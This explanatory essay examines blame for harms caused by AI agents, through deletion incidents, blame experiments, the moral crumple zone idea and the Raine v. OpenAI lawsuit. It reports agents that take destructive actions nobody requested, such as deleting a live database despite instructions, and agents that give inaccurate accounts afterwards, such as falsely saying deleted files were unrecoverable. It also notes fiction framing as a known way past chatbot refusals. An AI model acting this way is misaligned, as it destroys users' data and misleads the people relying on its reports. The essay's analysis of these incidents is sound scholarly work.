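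Amazon's second rebuttal, about outages on its shopping site, is more damaging. Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". By Quinn's account, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice from an AI tool that had read out-of-date internal documents. The engineer could have checked the advice, but it is strange to call bad advice from an AI tool unrelated to AI. Fortune (2026) adds that an internal document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that, according to CNBC, the reference disappeared before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims about these outages.

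OpenAI handled a similar problem more candidly. In July 2026 it investigated a handful of reports that its GPT-5.6 model had unexpectedly deleted files while working in Codex, the company's coding agent. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), most of the users had given Codex full access and were running it without automatic review or a sandbox, which confines a program to part of the computer. The model then tried to change the setting for the location of the user's home folder so that it could use a temporary folder instead, and deleted the real home folder by mistake. Sottiaux acknowledged both what the users had enabled and what the model had done wrong, while Amazon's statement covers only what the user had enabled.

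### PocketOS: a deletion nobody requested

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a programming tool, with an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), the agent was doing routine troubleshooting in a staging environment, a test copy of a live system, when it found a token that gave access to the company's infrastructure. It used the token to delete the live database, and the backups were lost too.

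*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours. Rental companies lost access to customer records and bookings over a weekend. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, announced that three months of reservations were gone, but the company recovered its data two days later.

Here, enough is known about the request to conclude that the agent chose the deletion. It hit a credential mismatch and deleted a database to "fix" it. Someone at PocketOS had made a real mistake by leaving a powerful key where the agent could use it, but nobody had asked it to delete anything. The agent also gave no warning, although it had been told not to take destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. That instruction was text for the model to follow and could not block a command. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research,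 told TechTarget that such guardrails are "suggestions rather than hard boundaries".

Crane blamed the industry, rather than one bad agent, for connecting agents to live systems faster than it was making those connections safe. Mallett concluded that businesses should invest in safeguards, but wrongly wrote that Anthropic operates Cursor. That mistake is easy to make, since one company supplied the model, another supplied the program around it, and a separate service accepted the deletion command without stopping it. This creates a practical difficulty for anyone in Crane's position, because each company can blame the others before any of them blames the user.

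### The 48,000 files: an explicit limit that failed

By contrast, a developer called Craig had more or less asked for a deletion in September 2026, and had said exactly where it should stop. He was working on software to analyse historical stock options data, and he told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make its changes in a test copy. Cross quotes the instruction as "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original".

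InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that he had given the agent eleven repair tasks and that the first ten went smoothly. The last was to rebuild the test copy, known as the mirror. The details of what followed come from the developer's own analysis, as told by Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*:

1. The agent found that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote a new one to delete the old mirror first.
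2. The mirror contained 614 Windows directory junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another place on the disk, in this case to the live project.
3. The script went through the junctions as if they were folders and deleted what it found on the other side.
4. It removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Only 7,332 of them belonged to the old mirror. The other 48,218 were the live project.

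The script processed roughly 540 files a second, so Craig had no chance to intervene. The agent didn't warn him until the script had finished, when it told him to stop and read because it had broken something.

Cross treats this as a case in which the agent misunderstood "copy", but it fits better among the slips described earlier, where the goal is right and the execution is wrong. The agent seems to have understood that it should delete the copy and spare the original, and then wrote a script that could not distinguish them. A human programmer could have made the same mistake, and some have certainly mishandled links of this kind. But Craig did not write the script, and a person who asks for a mirror to be rebuilt cannot be expected to review how the cleanup handles junctions.

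Reddit users blamed him anyway. His post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days, and according to a bot that summarises discussions, he was roasted for neglecting basic development practice. He had no up-to-date copy of the project on another machine. Users suggested recovery software and Windows' own stored snapshots, but it is not known whether he got the files back. TechRadar published both views within two days. *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* presented the loss as a terrifying warning about AI agents, while the summary line of Fadilpašić (2026), *'I broke something'*, called it "a classic case of FAFO", slang for taking a foolish risk and finding out what happens.

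The account rests on Craig's word, since nobody has independently confirmed the number of files, and his post is no longer on Reddit. Anthropic's documentation describes a sandbox that restricts which files a command can reach, but Antipov notes that it does not work on Windows unless the user also installs WSL2, a Linux system that runs inside Windows. Craig may have been careless about keeping copies, but he had no say in which operating systems the sandbox supported.

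### William Baude's notes: a harmless request

On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. When he came back from lunch, a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus were gone.

PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) reproduces the agent's message in Polish. The agent said that it had accidentally deleted the final syllabus for autumn 2026 and a set of notes from 2023, that they could not be restored, and that it had found one wrong citation while checking the pages. In fact, Baude recovered everything from Dropbox, a file storage service that keeps earlier versions.

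Nobody has disclosed which model or program Baude used, so the cause is unclear. It could have been a misreading, a bug in the tools or permissions wider than he realised. Baude had less reason than Craig or Crane to expect a deletion. Rebuilding a mirror involves deleting something, and an agent working on a company's servers is obviously near valuable data, whereas renumbering pages should not remove any files. Going to lunch was not careless either, because being able to leave is much of the reason for using an agent. Teitelman was similarly pleased that DWIM's users could go for coffee.

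Commentators were correspondingly gentle. PC Format advised readers to look after their backups and thought other agents had done worse. Cross blamed the lack of any check that the file operations matched the instruction, and recommended giving an agent write access only to the files it needs. In Baude's case, that was one set of notes. The advice is good, but following it would have required a law professor to set file permissions before changing some page numbers, and the program could have limited itself to that file without an instruction to do so.

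### Would a question have prevented these losses?

One rule is that an agent should ask when its doubt, multiplied by the possible loss, exceeds the inconvenience of asking. This rule works well for PocketOS. Crane's company would have needed only a few seconds to answer "Shall I delete the live database?", and almost anyone would have said no. The rule probably would have worked for Kiro too, if the question had mentioned that customers were using the system.

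Asking for confirmation would have done little for Craig. If Claude Code had asked whether to delete the old mirror, he would have said yes, and rightly. Seeing the script would have helped only if he had noticed how it treated junctions. A dry run that lists the files first is a better guard against a correct decision being carried out badly. The list would have shown 55,550 files for a mirror that held 7,332, a mismatch that would have been hard to miss.

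The experiments on vague instructions support this distinction. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, agents with exact instructions still did something wrong or extra in about a third of the runs in which they acted. Clear instructions reduce guessing but don't eliminate other errors. The same model also asked questions far more often in one program than in another, so whether a user like Crane gets a question depends partly on which program he bought.

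Stating the limit clearly, as Craig did, helps a great deal, but at scale it is not enough. Even with full instructions, agents in the tests by Huang and colleagues broke the limits in 1.3% of runs. If each of Craig's eleven tasks had carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one violation would have been

1 − 0.987¹¹ ≈ 13%.

The figure is only illustrative, since Huang and colleagues used other tasks and most violations would not destroy a project. But it suggests why ten successful tasks are weak evidence about the eleventh. It is normal for a user to become less watchful after ten successes, and the maker should expect it.

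Professional users do not check everything either. In a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, cited by TechTarget, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before saving it to the project. SonarSource sells software that checks code, so it benefits from the finding. James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, blamed the gap on pressure to deliver faster, which leads developers to give the AI "a bit too much latitude". The fault is partly the developers' and partly that of whoever sets the deadlines, and Amazon had also set a target for using the tools.

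### "You should have had backups"

Most of the blame directed at Craig was for not having a copy of his files on another machine. A copy would have reduced his loss to an afternoon's inconvenience, but the script would still have gone through the same junctions and deleted the same 48,218 files.

Whether the user had a backup doesn't establish who caused a deletion, because a backup changes only how much is lost. Baude lost almost nothing because he had Dropbox. Without it, he would have lost a year of notes, even though the agent would have acted the same way.

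Failing to take a precaution can still affect who pays. In *Froom v Butcher* (1975), the English Court of Appeal considered a driver who was not wearing a seat belt when he was hurt in a collision that was entirely the other driver's fault. Lord Denning distinguished the cause of the accident from the cause of the damage. He suggested reducing compensation by 25% if a belt would have prevented the injuries altogether, by 15% if it would have made them considerably less severe, and not at all if it would have made no difference. The injured driver's compensation was reduced, but the driver at fault still had to pay most of it.

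By analogy, a user without backups might recover less in damages from a maker that was otherwise liable, but it would be odd for him to recover nothing. Whether the law compensates people for lost data at all is a separate matter. The analogy slightly favors the makers, because a colliding car doesn't unfasten the other driver's seat belt, whereas an agent can delete the user's backups. Craig had a form of backup in Git, the standard program for recording versions of a project, but the script destroyed its stored contents along with everything else. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the data behind them. PocketOS lost its backups in the same nine seconds as its database. Critics should use "backups" to mean copies that the agent can't reach, as Cross does. Many users won't know that an agent can reach theirs until they need them.

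PocketOS had more reason than Craig to keep such copies, because the records in effect belonged to its customers. A rental company that lost a weekend's bookings could fairly complain to PocketOS about the backups and to the agent's makers about the deletion.

In its March statement, Amazon distinguished the cause of the damage from its size, though to its own advantage. It said that its systems had allowed a "user error to have broader impact than it should have". The company thus accepted responsibility for how far the damage spread but left its engineers responsible for starting it. Craig's critics, by contrast, blamed him for causing his loss because he was responsible for its size.

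### What an agent's apology is worth

Several of these agents apologised. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself and got what he called a written confession. The agent listed the safety rules it had violated and added that "you never asked me to delete anything". Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that Baude's agent wrote that he was right to be angry and that it had deleted his files "through my own carelessness".

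A language model writes these messages the same way it writes anything else, by producing text that suits the conversation so far, which by then includes the commands, their results and the user's angry replies. The model can accurately repeat what is in that record, but it has no separate memory of why it acted. An accusation also makes a contrite answer likely, whether or not the answer is accurate. The messages still read like admissions, and journalists tend to quote them that way.

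The parts of an apology therefore deserve different amounts of trust. "You never asked me to delete anything" is useful because anyone with the conversation can check it. The list of broken rules proves that the rules were in the agent's instructions. The agent's stated motive, fixing a credential mismatch, is plausible if the mismatch appears in the log just before the deletion. "Carelessness" is almost useless because it judges the agent's conduct without explaining how a request about page numbers led to a deleted syllabus.

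Some apologies are plainly wrong or confused. Baude's agent told him that his files could not be restored, but he restored them. A user who believed the agent might have stopped looking. On Google's developer forum, Saw_Moe posted a message in which an agent admitted running a command that deleted a whole project by accident. In the next sentence, the agent shifted the blame from its own choice to the command, writing that the command "went rogue". Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that another agent wiped a developer's home folder in August 2026 and offered "Sorry, typo". The word "typo" makes a destructive command sound like a person hitting the wrong key.

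People tend to believe an employee who admits a mistake, partly because the employee could lose their job by admitting it. An AI agent risks nothing by apologizing, and its apology does not commit its maker to anything.

A log is much better evidence than an agent's apology. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's analysis of how Claude Code deleted most of what was on a user's Mac. The command listed three project folders to delete and then the user's entire home directory. The analysis is as dramatic as any apology, but it cites a specific line that a sceptic can read. In the discussion *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, a commenter raised the user's possible role by bringing up the option that makes Claude Code run commands without asking, whose name begins with "dangerously". If that option was on, it explains why nobody got the chance to refuse the command, but the agent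 still added the home directory.

Logs can also show that an agent did not delete the data. One developer publicly accused Claude Code of repeatedly wiping unsaved changes from a project, then found that the cause was a tool they had built and left running. If they had demanded an apology before finding the cause, Claude Code might well have apologized for something it hadn't done.

To judge whether the user was at fault in the Kiro outage, we would need to know what the engineers typed, whether Kiro displayed its plan to delete the environment, and whether anyone approved that plan. The Financial Times reports that Amazon wrote an internal postmortem. Amazon has said publicly that the user was at fault, but it has not published the evidence others would need to check that conclusion.

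## Experiments on whom people blame

Amazon had a product to protect when it blamed its engineers. Psychologists have tested similar cases on people with nothing at stake, usually by describing an invented accident and asking how much blame each party deserves. In the study closest to the case of a misread request, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied who set the goal and who chose the means.

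### The bank-hacking story

Each participant read a short account of a crime in which a widely used AI system hacked hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, costing the bank and its customers millions of dollars. A user called Henry Brown had asked the AI to "generate money quickly". He had not mentioned banks or crime, and the AI decided by itself that hacking accounts was the best way to carry out his request.

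Participants then rated Brown and the AI from 0 to 100 on how much each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved, how well each could have foreseen the outcome, and how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution. They rated each party separately, so a participant could give both 90. The ratings therefore do not have to add up to 100, unlike the percentages a jury assigns under comparative fault.

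In Study 1, 50 people gave the AI an average blame rating of 78.4 and Brown 45.0. Study 2 gave a different version of the story to each of three groups of just over 50 people. In one version, Brown specified both the goal and the means by telling the AI to get the money by infiltrating accounts at the bank. In another, he set only the goal, as in Study 1. In the last, he set neither. He had told the AI only that he wanted to raise funds for a political campaign, and the AI concluded that money would increase its own influence.

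| What the user did | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hack | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Asked for money | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Talked about needing money | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants blamed Brown 37 points less when he did not choose the means. Whether he had set the goal made almost no difference, although an experiment with groups this small could easily miss a ten-point difference.

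This fits the idea that a user is less to blame for a step the software chose, but the two versions of the experiment also differed in what the user seemed to intend. The version with the explicit order calls Brown "a malicious user", and anyone who tells an AI to break into a bank intends a crime. Participants may have blamed him more for his intention than for the detail of his instructions. To separate the two, an experiment would need to test an innocent user who specifies a harmful means by mistake, such as a person who types the wrong folder into a deletion command.

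Participants disagreed widely about how much Brown was to blame for asking for money. The average was 49.7, but some blamed him heavily and others hardly at all. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average, was 31. Answers scattered evenly from 0 to 100 would have given about 29. Participants agreed much more about the Brown who ordered the hack, where the standard deviation was 23.

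Hacking a bank is an extreme response to "generate money quickly", and clearly not a permissible reading of it under agency law. If a user says "delete the old backups" and an agent deletes database snapshots, the user might well have wanted that, and people might blame this user more than they blamed Brown. All five of Carro and Lagnado's studies use the same bank scenario, so they cannot show how blame changes as the agent's actions get closer to what the user asked for.

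The cases were also imaginary, and the paid participants, in Britain and the United States, had lost nothing. Brown had lost nothing either, whereas the users whose agents deleted their files were the victims. Participants were also told facts that people usually dispute in real cases, such as that the AI acted "autonomously". In the Kiro case, nobody outside Amazon knows what the engineers typed.

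Knowing the outcome probably also distorted the ratings. In *Who is responsible?*, a philosophical paper on robot errors, Stedtler and Leventi (2025) point out that people who know how something ended overestimate how predictable it was, which can lead them to blame victims. The hacking story opens with the hack. Participants gave Brown 42 out of 100 for being able to foresee that a request for money would end in a bank robbery, which seems high.

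### The same act by a person and by an AI

In Study 3, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. In one version, an AI told Brown to hack the accounts, and he did. Participants rated his blame at about 87 and the AI's at about 57. (These figures are rounded because the study's text and tables differ slightly.) Brown's rating had also been about 87 when he gave the order and the AI carried it out.

In the other version, the AI said only "generate money quickly", and Brown came up with the hacking. He received about 94, roughly 20 points more than an AI that had made the same choice. The AI that made the vague request received about 25, roughly half what Brown had received for the same request.

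Carro and Lagnado think autonomy explains the result. A person can refuse an order, so someone who obeys a criminal order seems to share its purpose, while an AI that obeys seems more like a tool. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much control participants thought each party had. Also, in the swapped story the AI wants the money to launch its own political campaign, which some participants may have found hard to take seriously.

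### A careless developer, and an AI in two parts

Study 4 added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Brown ordered the hack, the developer knew from its own tests that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where Brown asked only for money, the developer had not tested the system adequately. Brown left the AI running while he went grocery shopping, and the developer said that users were expected to supervise it continuously.

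Study 5 left the developer out and described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the steps and an "agentic tool" that carried them out. About 160 people took part in each study, half in each version.

| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer added, user ordered the hack | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| Developer added, user asked for money | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| AI in two parts, user ordered the hack | 92.9 | 48.1 (model), 49.7 (tool) | – |
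| AI in two parts, user asked for money | 28.2 | 69.9 (model), 79.3 (tool) | – |

The detail that matters most for real products is that Brown went shopping and left the agent alone. The developer had said that Brown should have been watching, but participants still gave Brown less than half the blame they gave the developer. No version of the experiment kept Brown at home for comparison, so this doesn't show that leaving an agent alone is blameless. But a company that answers a complaint with "you should have supervised it" may persuade fewer people than it hopes, at least if it skipped its own tests.

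Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding the developer took blame off the user, comparing Brown's 36.4 in Study 4 with his 49.7 in Study 2. But the story in Study 2 mentioned his political campaign, while those in Studies 1 and 4 did not. Study 1, where he received 45.0, is therefore a better match. The fall from 45.0 to 36.4 could be due to chance in samples of this size. The people in Study 4 were also about nine years older on average than those in Studies 1 and 2, and people were not randomly assigned to the different studies.

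The blame ratings for the developer are firmer evidence because they come from within one study. When Brown asked only for money, participants blamed the developer more than the AI that did the hacking. They blamed the developer about equally for ignoring its test results and for not testing properly. The developer was negligent in both cases, so it remains unclear how people would judge a company that tested carefully but whose product still robbed a bank. That case would probably be harder for a court, too.

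The effect of splitting the AI looks more solid. Brown's blame for asking for money was 28.2, about 17 points lower than in Study 1. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants spread responsibility over more parts and so left less for the user. They also report that splitting the AI lowered its rating as a cause from 79.5 to 68.7. That result is doubtful because they say they averaged the ratings of the two parts, but 68.7 is the rating of the language model alone. The average is 73.5.

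Participants put somewhat more blame on the tool that acted than on the model that gave it instructions. A court might reasonably blame the model more, since the model selected the crime. Many real agents are split in this way. In the PocketOS case, one company had supplied the model and another the program around it.

### Earlier experiments on computers, robots and cars

In some of the earlier work, unlike in the bank story, people judged their own failures. In *Are Computers Scapegoats?* (1998), Youngme Moon and Clifford Nass had people work on a task with a computer and then gave them a good or a bad result. People tend to take credit for success and blame others for failure, and Moon and Nass wanted to know whether they would treat a computer the same way. When the computer's manner resembled the user's personality, users blamed it less for failure and gave it more credit for success.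 If that holds for AI agents, a user who gets on well with an agent may be slow to blame it, whatever it did.

In *Who Should I Blame?* (2006), Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. People who worked with the more autonomous robot gave it more credit and more blame, and gave less of both to themselves and the other people involved. Explanations reduced the blame people put on one another but not on the robot.

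Carro and Lagnado's main result agrees with what Kim and Hinds found about autonomy twenty years earlier, though Carro and Lagnado studied onlookers instead of participants in the task. Stedtler and Leventi describe another experiment with the same pattern, in which people blamed a robot without autonomy about as much as they blamed the surroundings, and an autonomous robot almost as much as a person. The effect is common but not universal, since Stedtler and Leventi also cite a study in which people assigned more responsibility to partners that seemed to have less agency.

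Research on cars seems to conflict with the bank story. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked 786 Americans about cars with two drivers, one to drive and one to step in if the first made an error. Each driver could be a person or a machine. In every story the car killed a pedestrian. Participants rated both drivers from 0 to 100 for blame and for causing the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

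In the version most like Tesla's Autopilot, the machine stayed in its lane, where a pedestrian was walking, and the person failed to step in and swerve. The person received a blame rating of 72.7 and the machine 57.2. When a second machine had the job of stepping in and also failed, the first machine received about 68. The first machine behaved identically in both stories but received about 11 points less blame when a person was responsible for stepping in.

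This happened only when both drivers erred. If the person was driving correctly and the machine swerved into the pedestrian, the machine received 83.9 and the person 19.3. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be lenient with carmakers whenever a driver had also made a mistake. The Tesla jury put most of the fault on the driver but assigned some to the company.

The published version, Awad and Levine (2020), adds two studies and makes the effect look less dependable. The extra blame for the person was about 17 points in each of the first two studies, 11 in a later one with 375 people, and only 2.6 in the largest, with 2,000 people. Carro and Lagnado cite two newer studies of automated vehicles in which people blamed the system more than the human.

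The car and bank results can mostly be reconciled by considering whether the person also did something wrong. A driver who is supposed to watch the road and doesn't has made a mistake, but asking an AI for money is not obviously a mistake. In both lines of research, people blamed the machine when only the machine did wrong. When both did wrong, they usually blamed the person more than the machine, as with the inattentive driver, the Brown who ordered the hack and the Brown who obeyed an order. The exception is the Brown who went shopping. According to the developer, he too had neglected a duty to watch, but participants blamed him far less than the AI, perhaps because they did not accept that he had that duty.

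### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people hold a human responsible for the behaviour of a system they had limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human in an automated system can instead protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military AI, traces the underlying idea to work on human error in the 1980s.

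Elish built the concept on two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, and they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the accident was "Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had made a bad decision, but they had the wrong information, and the plant's managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters.

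In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot could not work without them, so it disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. At the steepest angles, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed, as if he had done something wrong. All 228 people on board died. The French investigators named several causes, including the aircraft's feedback to the crew, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

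Elish noticed that the certification standards help to explain this, because they count an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover itself is the problem, officially only the pilot has failed.

Elish then applied the idea to a newer accident, in which an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and running it had disabled the car's factory-fitted safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault and that police might seek charges against the driver. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recounts that prosecutors later charged the driver with negligent homicide. She may have been watching a television programme on her phone, so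 she is a poor example of an innocent operator. Elish's better point is that people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely needs intervention, and Uber's safety plan depended on someone doing so.

Elish also gave a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses when technicians entered commands quickly in a certain way, while its screen indicated that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. By the time the story became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault, and the technicians could not have seen it. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly where an accident is sudden and well publicised and the operator could see that something was wrong.

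### Do the experiments support it?

In the bank story, participants gave the AI 24 points more blame than the user who had asked only for money, so people don't always blame the nearest human more than the machine. This is consistent with Elish's moral crumple zone, which concerns people who receive more blame than their control justifies. A user can be in that position even if the AI receives more blame.

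Some of the results fit this reading well. When Brown asked for nothing and only talked about his campaign, he still received a blame rating of 49.4 out of 100. In Study 3, he got more blame than an AI for the same act in every role. In the car experiments, participants judged the machine less harshly just because a person had also failed. That last result is the closest to a crumple zone in an experiment, though the study with 2,000 people suggests that the effect may be weak.

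In Elish's cases, human operators draw attention away from the companies behind the technology, but when Carro and Lagnado included a developer in the story, participants blamed it heavily. This may be because the story told them exactly what the developer had done wrong. Newspaper readers in 1979 knew that an operator had shut off the pumps long before they knew about the filters. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) similarly argues that observers focus on the nearest operator because a failure to intervene is the easiest thing to see. On this view, the experiments and the accidents are consistent, and the crumple zone comes largely from who has the facts first. Amazon, for instance, announced "user error" without publishing its postmortem.

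Elish chose her accidents to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how common it is, and she was writing about public perceptions rather than legal liability. The experiments use hundreds of participants but leave out the press, the police and the company's lawyers. Neither her accidents nor the experiments cover the situation AI agents now create most often, in which software proposes an action and a user clicks "yes". By clicking, a person who had merely made a request could become something like a safety driver, who has a duty to watch and has visibly failed to do it. People might then blame the user much more than they blamed Brown. A simple experiment could test this by using the same bank and adding one confirmation prompt.

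### "You can always just walk away"

Ratings don't reveal much about why people fault a user. For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people over Zoom and showed them seven invented conversations in which a chatbot behaved badly. In one, it insulted a person who had asked for a confidence boost. In another, it judged that a worker was falling behind and, for 48 hours, blocked everything on the computer except work.

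Banks had asked about the AI's behaviour, but in all seven scenarios participants criticised the user. One found it strange that anyone would keep arguing with an AI and said, "You can always just walk away." Another would have switched to a different model. Several found the exchange funny rather than wrong because they thought the chatbot had behaved badly and the user had been foolish to play along. When a chatbot revealed that it had been using a person's conversations to improve itself and increase its profits, some said the user should have known.

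The more experienced users often blamed the prompt. "I think the person did not give clear parameters," one said. Similarly, Reddit users who knew how to prevent such a loss had little sympathy for the developer who lost 48,000 files. Expertise may make a mistake look easier to avoid than it was. Other participants, including some who never used such systems, blamed the programmers, reasoning that software does only what someone made it do.

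Banks's sample was small and leaned liberal, one person analysed the interviews, and the study was not designed to measure blame for users, so it can't show how common these reactions are. It does identify an assumption worth questioning, that users can deal with a misbehaving AI by walking away. This works with a rude chatbot because the harm stops when the conversation does. It helps little if the chatbot has already locked the computer, and not at all if an agent deletes files in nine seconds.

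### How people blame and how they should

Carro and Lagnado aimed to describe how people judge, not to recommend that the law follow those judgments. But courts rely partly on common sense to decide what caused a harm, so these intuitions can influence verdicts whether or not they are sound.

Participants were right to blame Brown less when the AI chose the crime, because he had no reason to expect that step and could not have guarded against it, while the developer could have. They also blamed him less when the story described the AI as a model and a tool, which is harder to defend because he had typed the same words with the same purpose. The number of components in a product is irrelevant to how careless a user was, unless the user could have known about them and acted differently.

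A human-like manner can also draw blame away from the company behind an AI system. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* summarises an experiment in which people blamed an AI more if they thought it had a human-like mind. When they had to divide the blame, they also tended to give the company less. Stedtler and Leventi add that people prefer robots that blame themselves for mistakes. An agent that apologises for its "own carelessness" could therefore shield its maker from blame, even if nobody designed it to.

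Stuart and Kneer (2021) note in *Guilty Artificial Minds* that people blame AI, although philosophers consider this patently absurd. Awad and colleagues found that people gave similar ratings to a car and to the company that made it, and suggest that people who blame the machine may mean to blame those behind it. If so, most of the 73.7 points that Carro and Lagnado's participants gave the AI belong to its developer. Otherwise, participants mostly blamed something that can neither pay compensation nor feel shame, and the user is the only person they blamed.

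*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* proposes judging the nearest human by whether their role demanded too much of them or placed conflicting demands on them. This is a better test than how visible their failure was. Under it, the Brown who ordered a bank robbery has no defence. The Brown who went shopping has a good defence if the AI would have shown him nothing to object to, but the story doesn't say what was on his screen.

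## Raine v. OpenAI: terms of use as a defence

In one of the bank-hacking stories, a fictional developer said that users were expected to supervise its AI continuously. Real AI companies put similar expectations in their terms of use. In November 2025, OpenAI relied on its terms in its answer to a lawsuit over the death of a 16-year-old boy.

### The lawsuit

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn. They say that ChatGPT discouraged their son from seeking help and assisted with his plans.

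OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death. It argued that if the death could be attributed to any cause, that cause was at least partly Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that the company cited terms that required under-18s to have a parent's consent and prohibited both using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm and bypassing its safety measures. It also cited a clause in which users accept that use of ChatGPT is "at your sole risk".

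OpenAI said in its filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis lines and trusted people more than 100 times. According to Carrier Management, the filing also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he first used it, and that people he turned to had ignored him. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

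The public has seen only part of the evidence. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the family had quoted selected portions of the chats, but it gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025 it added that the family wanted to keep only some of the transcripts sealed.

In February 2026 a judge joined *Raine* to eleven other suits against OpenAI and paused them all until another judge could take over. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) notes that OpenAI supported this and Adam's father opposed it. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that by late July there were about two dozen suits and the families' lawyers expected 50 or more. The judge was still working out how to proceed. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco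 Courtroom* describes families still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

### When misuse defeats a claim

Misuse is a complete defence to a product claim only in unusual cases. Under California's standard jury instructions, the maker must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that it should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. Foreseeable misuse does not defeat the claim, but it can reduce the damages under comparative fault, which California has applied to product claims since 1978.

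Only one of the five labels in OpenAI's answer, "unforeseeable", meets that test. "Unauthorized" and "improper" mean that Adam broke the company's rules, and "unintended" means that he used ChatGPT for something other than its purpose, as people do with a kitchen chair when they stand on it. Lawyers list every possible defence in an answer because they may lose any they leave out, so the list doesn't show which one OpenAI thinks is strongest.

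A rule against a use is usually evidence that the use was foreseeable, because a company rarely prohibits something it has never thought of. OpenAI prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm, and it says that ChatGPT referred Adam to help more than 100 times, so it plainly expected some users to be suicidal. The rule about parental consent has the same weakness as a defence. The petition that San Francisco Superior Court granted cites a Pew Research Center survey in which twice as many American teenagers said they used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 as in 2023. OpenAI had good reason to expect that some of them had not asked their parents.

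The company could argue more narrowly that it foresaw suicidal users but not how Adam would get round its safeguards. His parents say he did so by giving harmless reasons for his questions, for example that he was "building a character". But people had been using fiction to get past ChatGPT's refusals since its release in 2022, and it was among the first methods anyone testing the safeguards would have tried.

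Foreseeability is a more promising defence when a user harms somebody else. A woman has sued OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what he planned. Whether that is right depends on what he typed, but a company can generally claim to know less about a plan to attack strangers than about a danger its own product keeps detecting.

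The "sole risk" clause is also weak against the Raines' product claims. American courts generally do not let the seller of a new product use a disclaimer to defeat a claim for personal injury caused by a defect. California also lets minors cancel most of their contracts. A court might give the clause more weight if it decided ChatGPT was a service, since California courts enforce some waivers of negligence claims, such as those gym members sign.

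### A hundred warnings

The warnings and the circumvention help OpenAI more than the terms do, because the first two concern what happened in the conversations. If ChatGPT repeatedly urged Adam to get help and he lied to stop the warnings, the company can argue that it took precautions and he defeated them.

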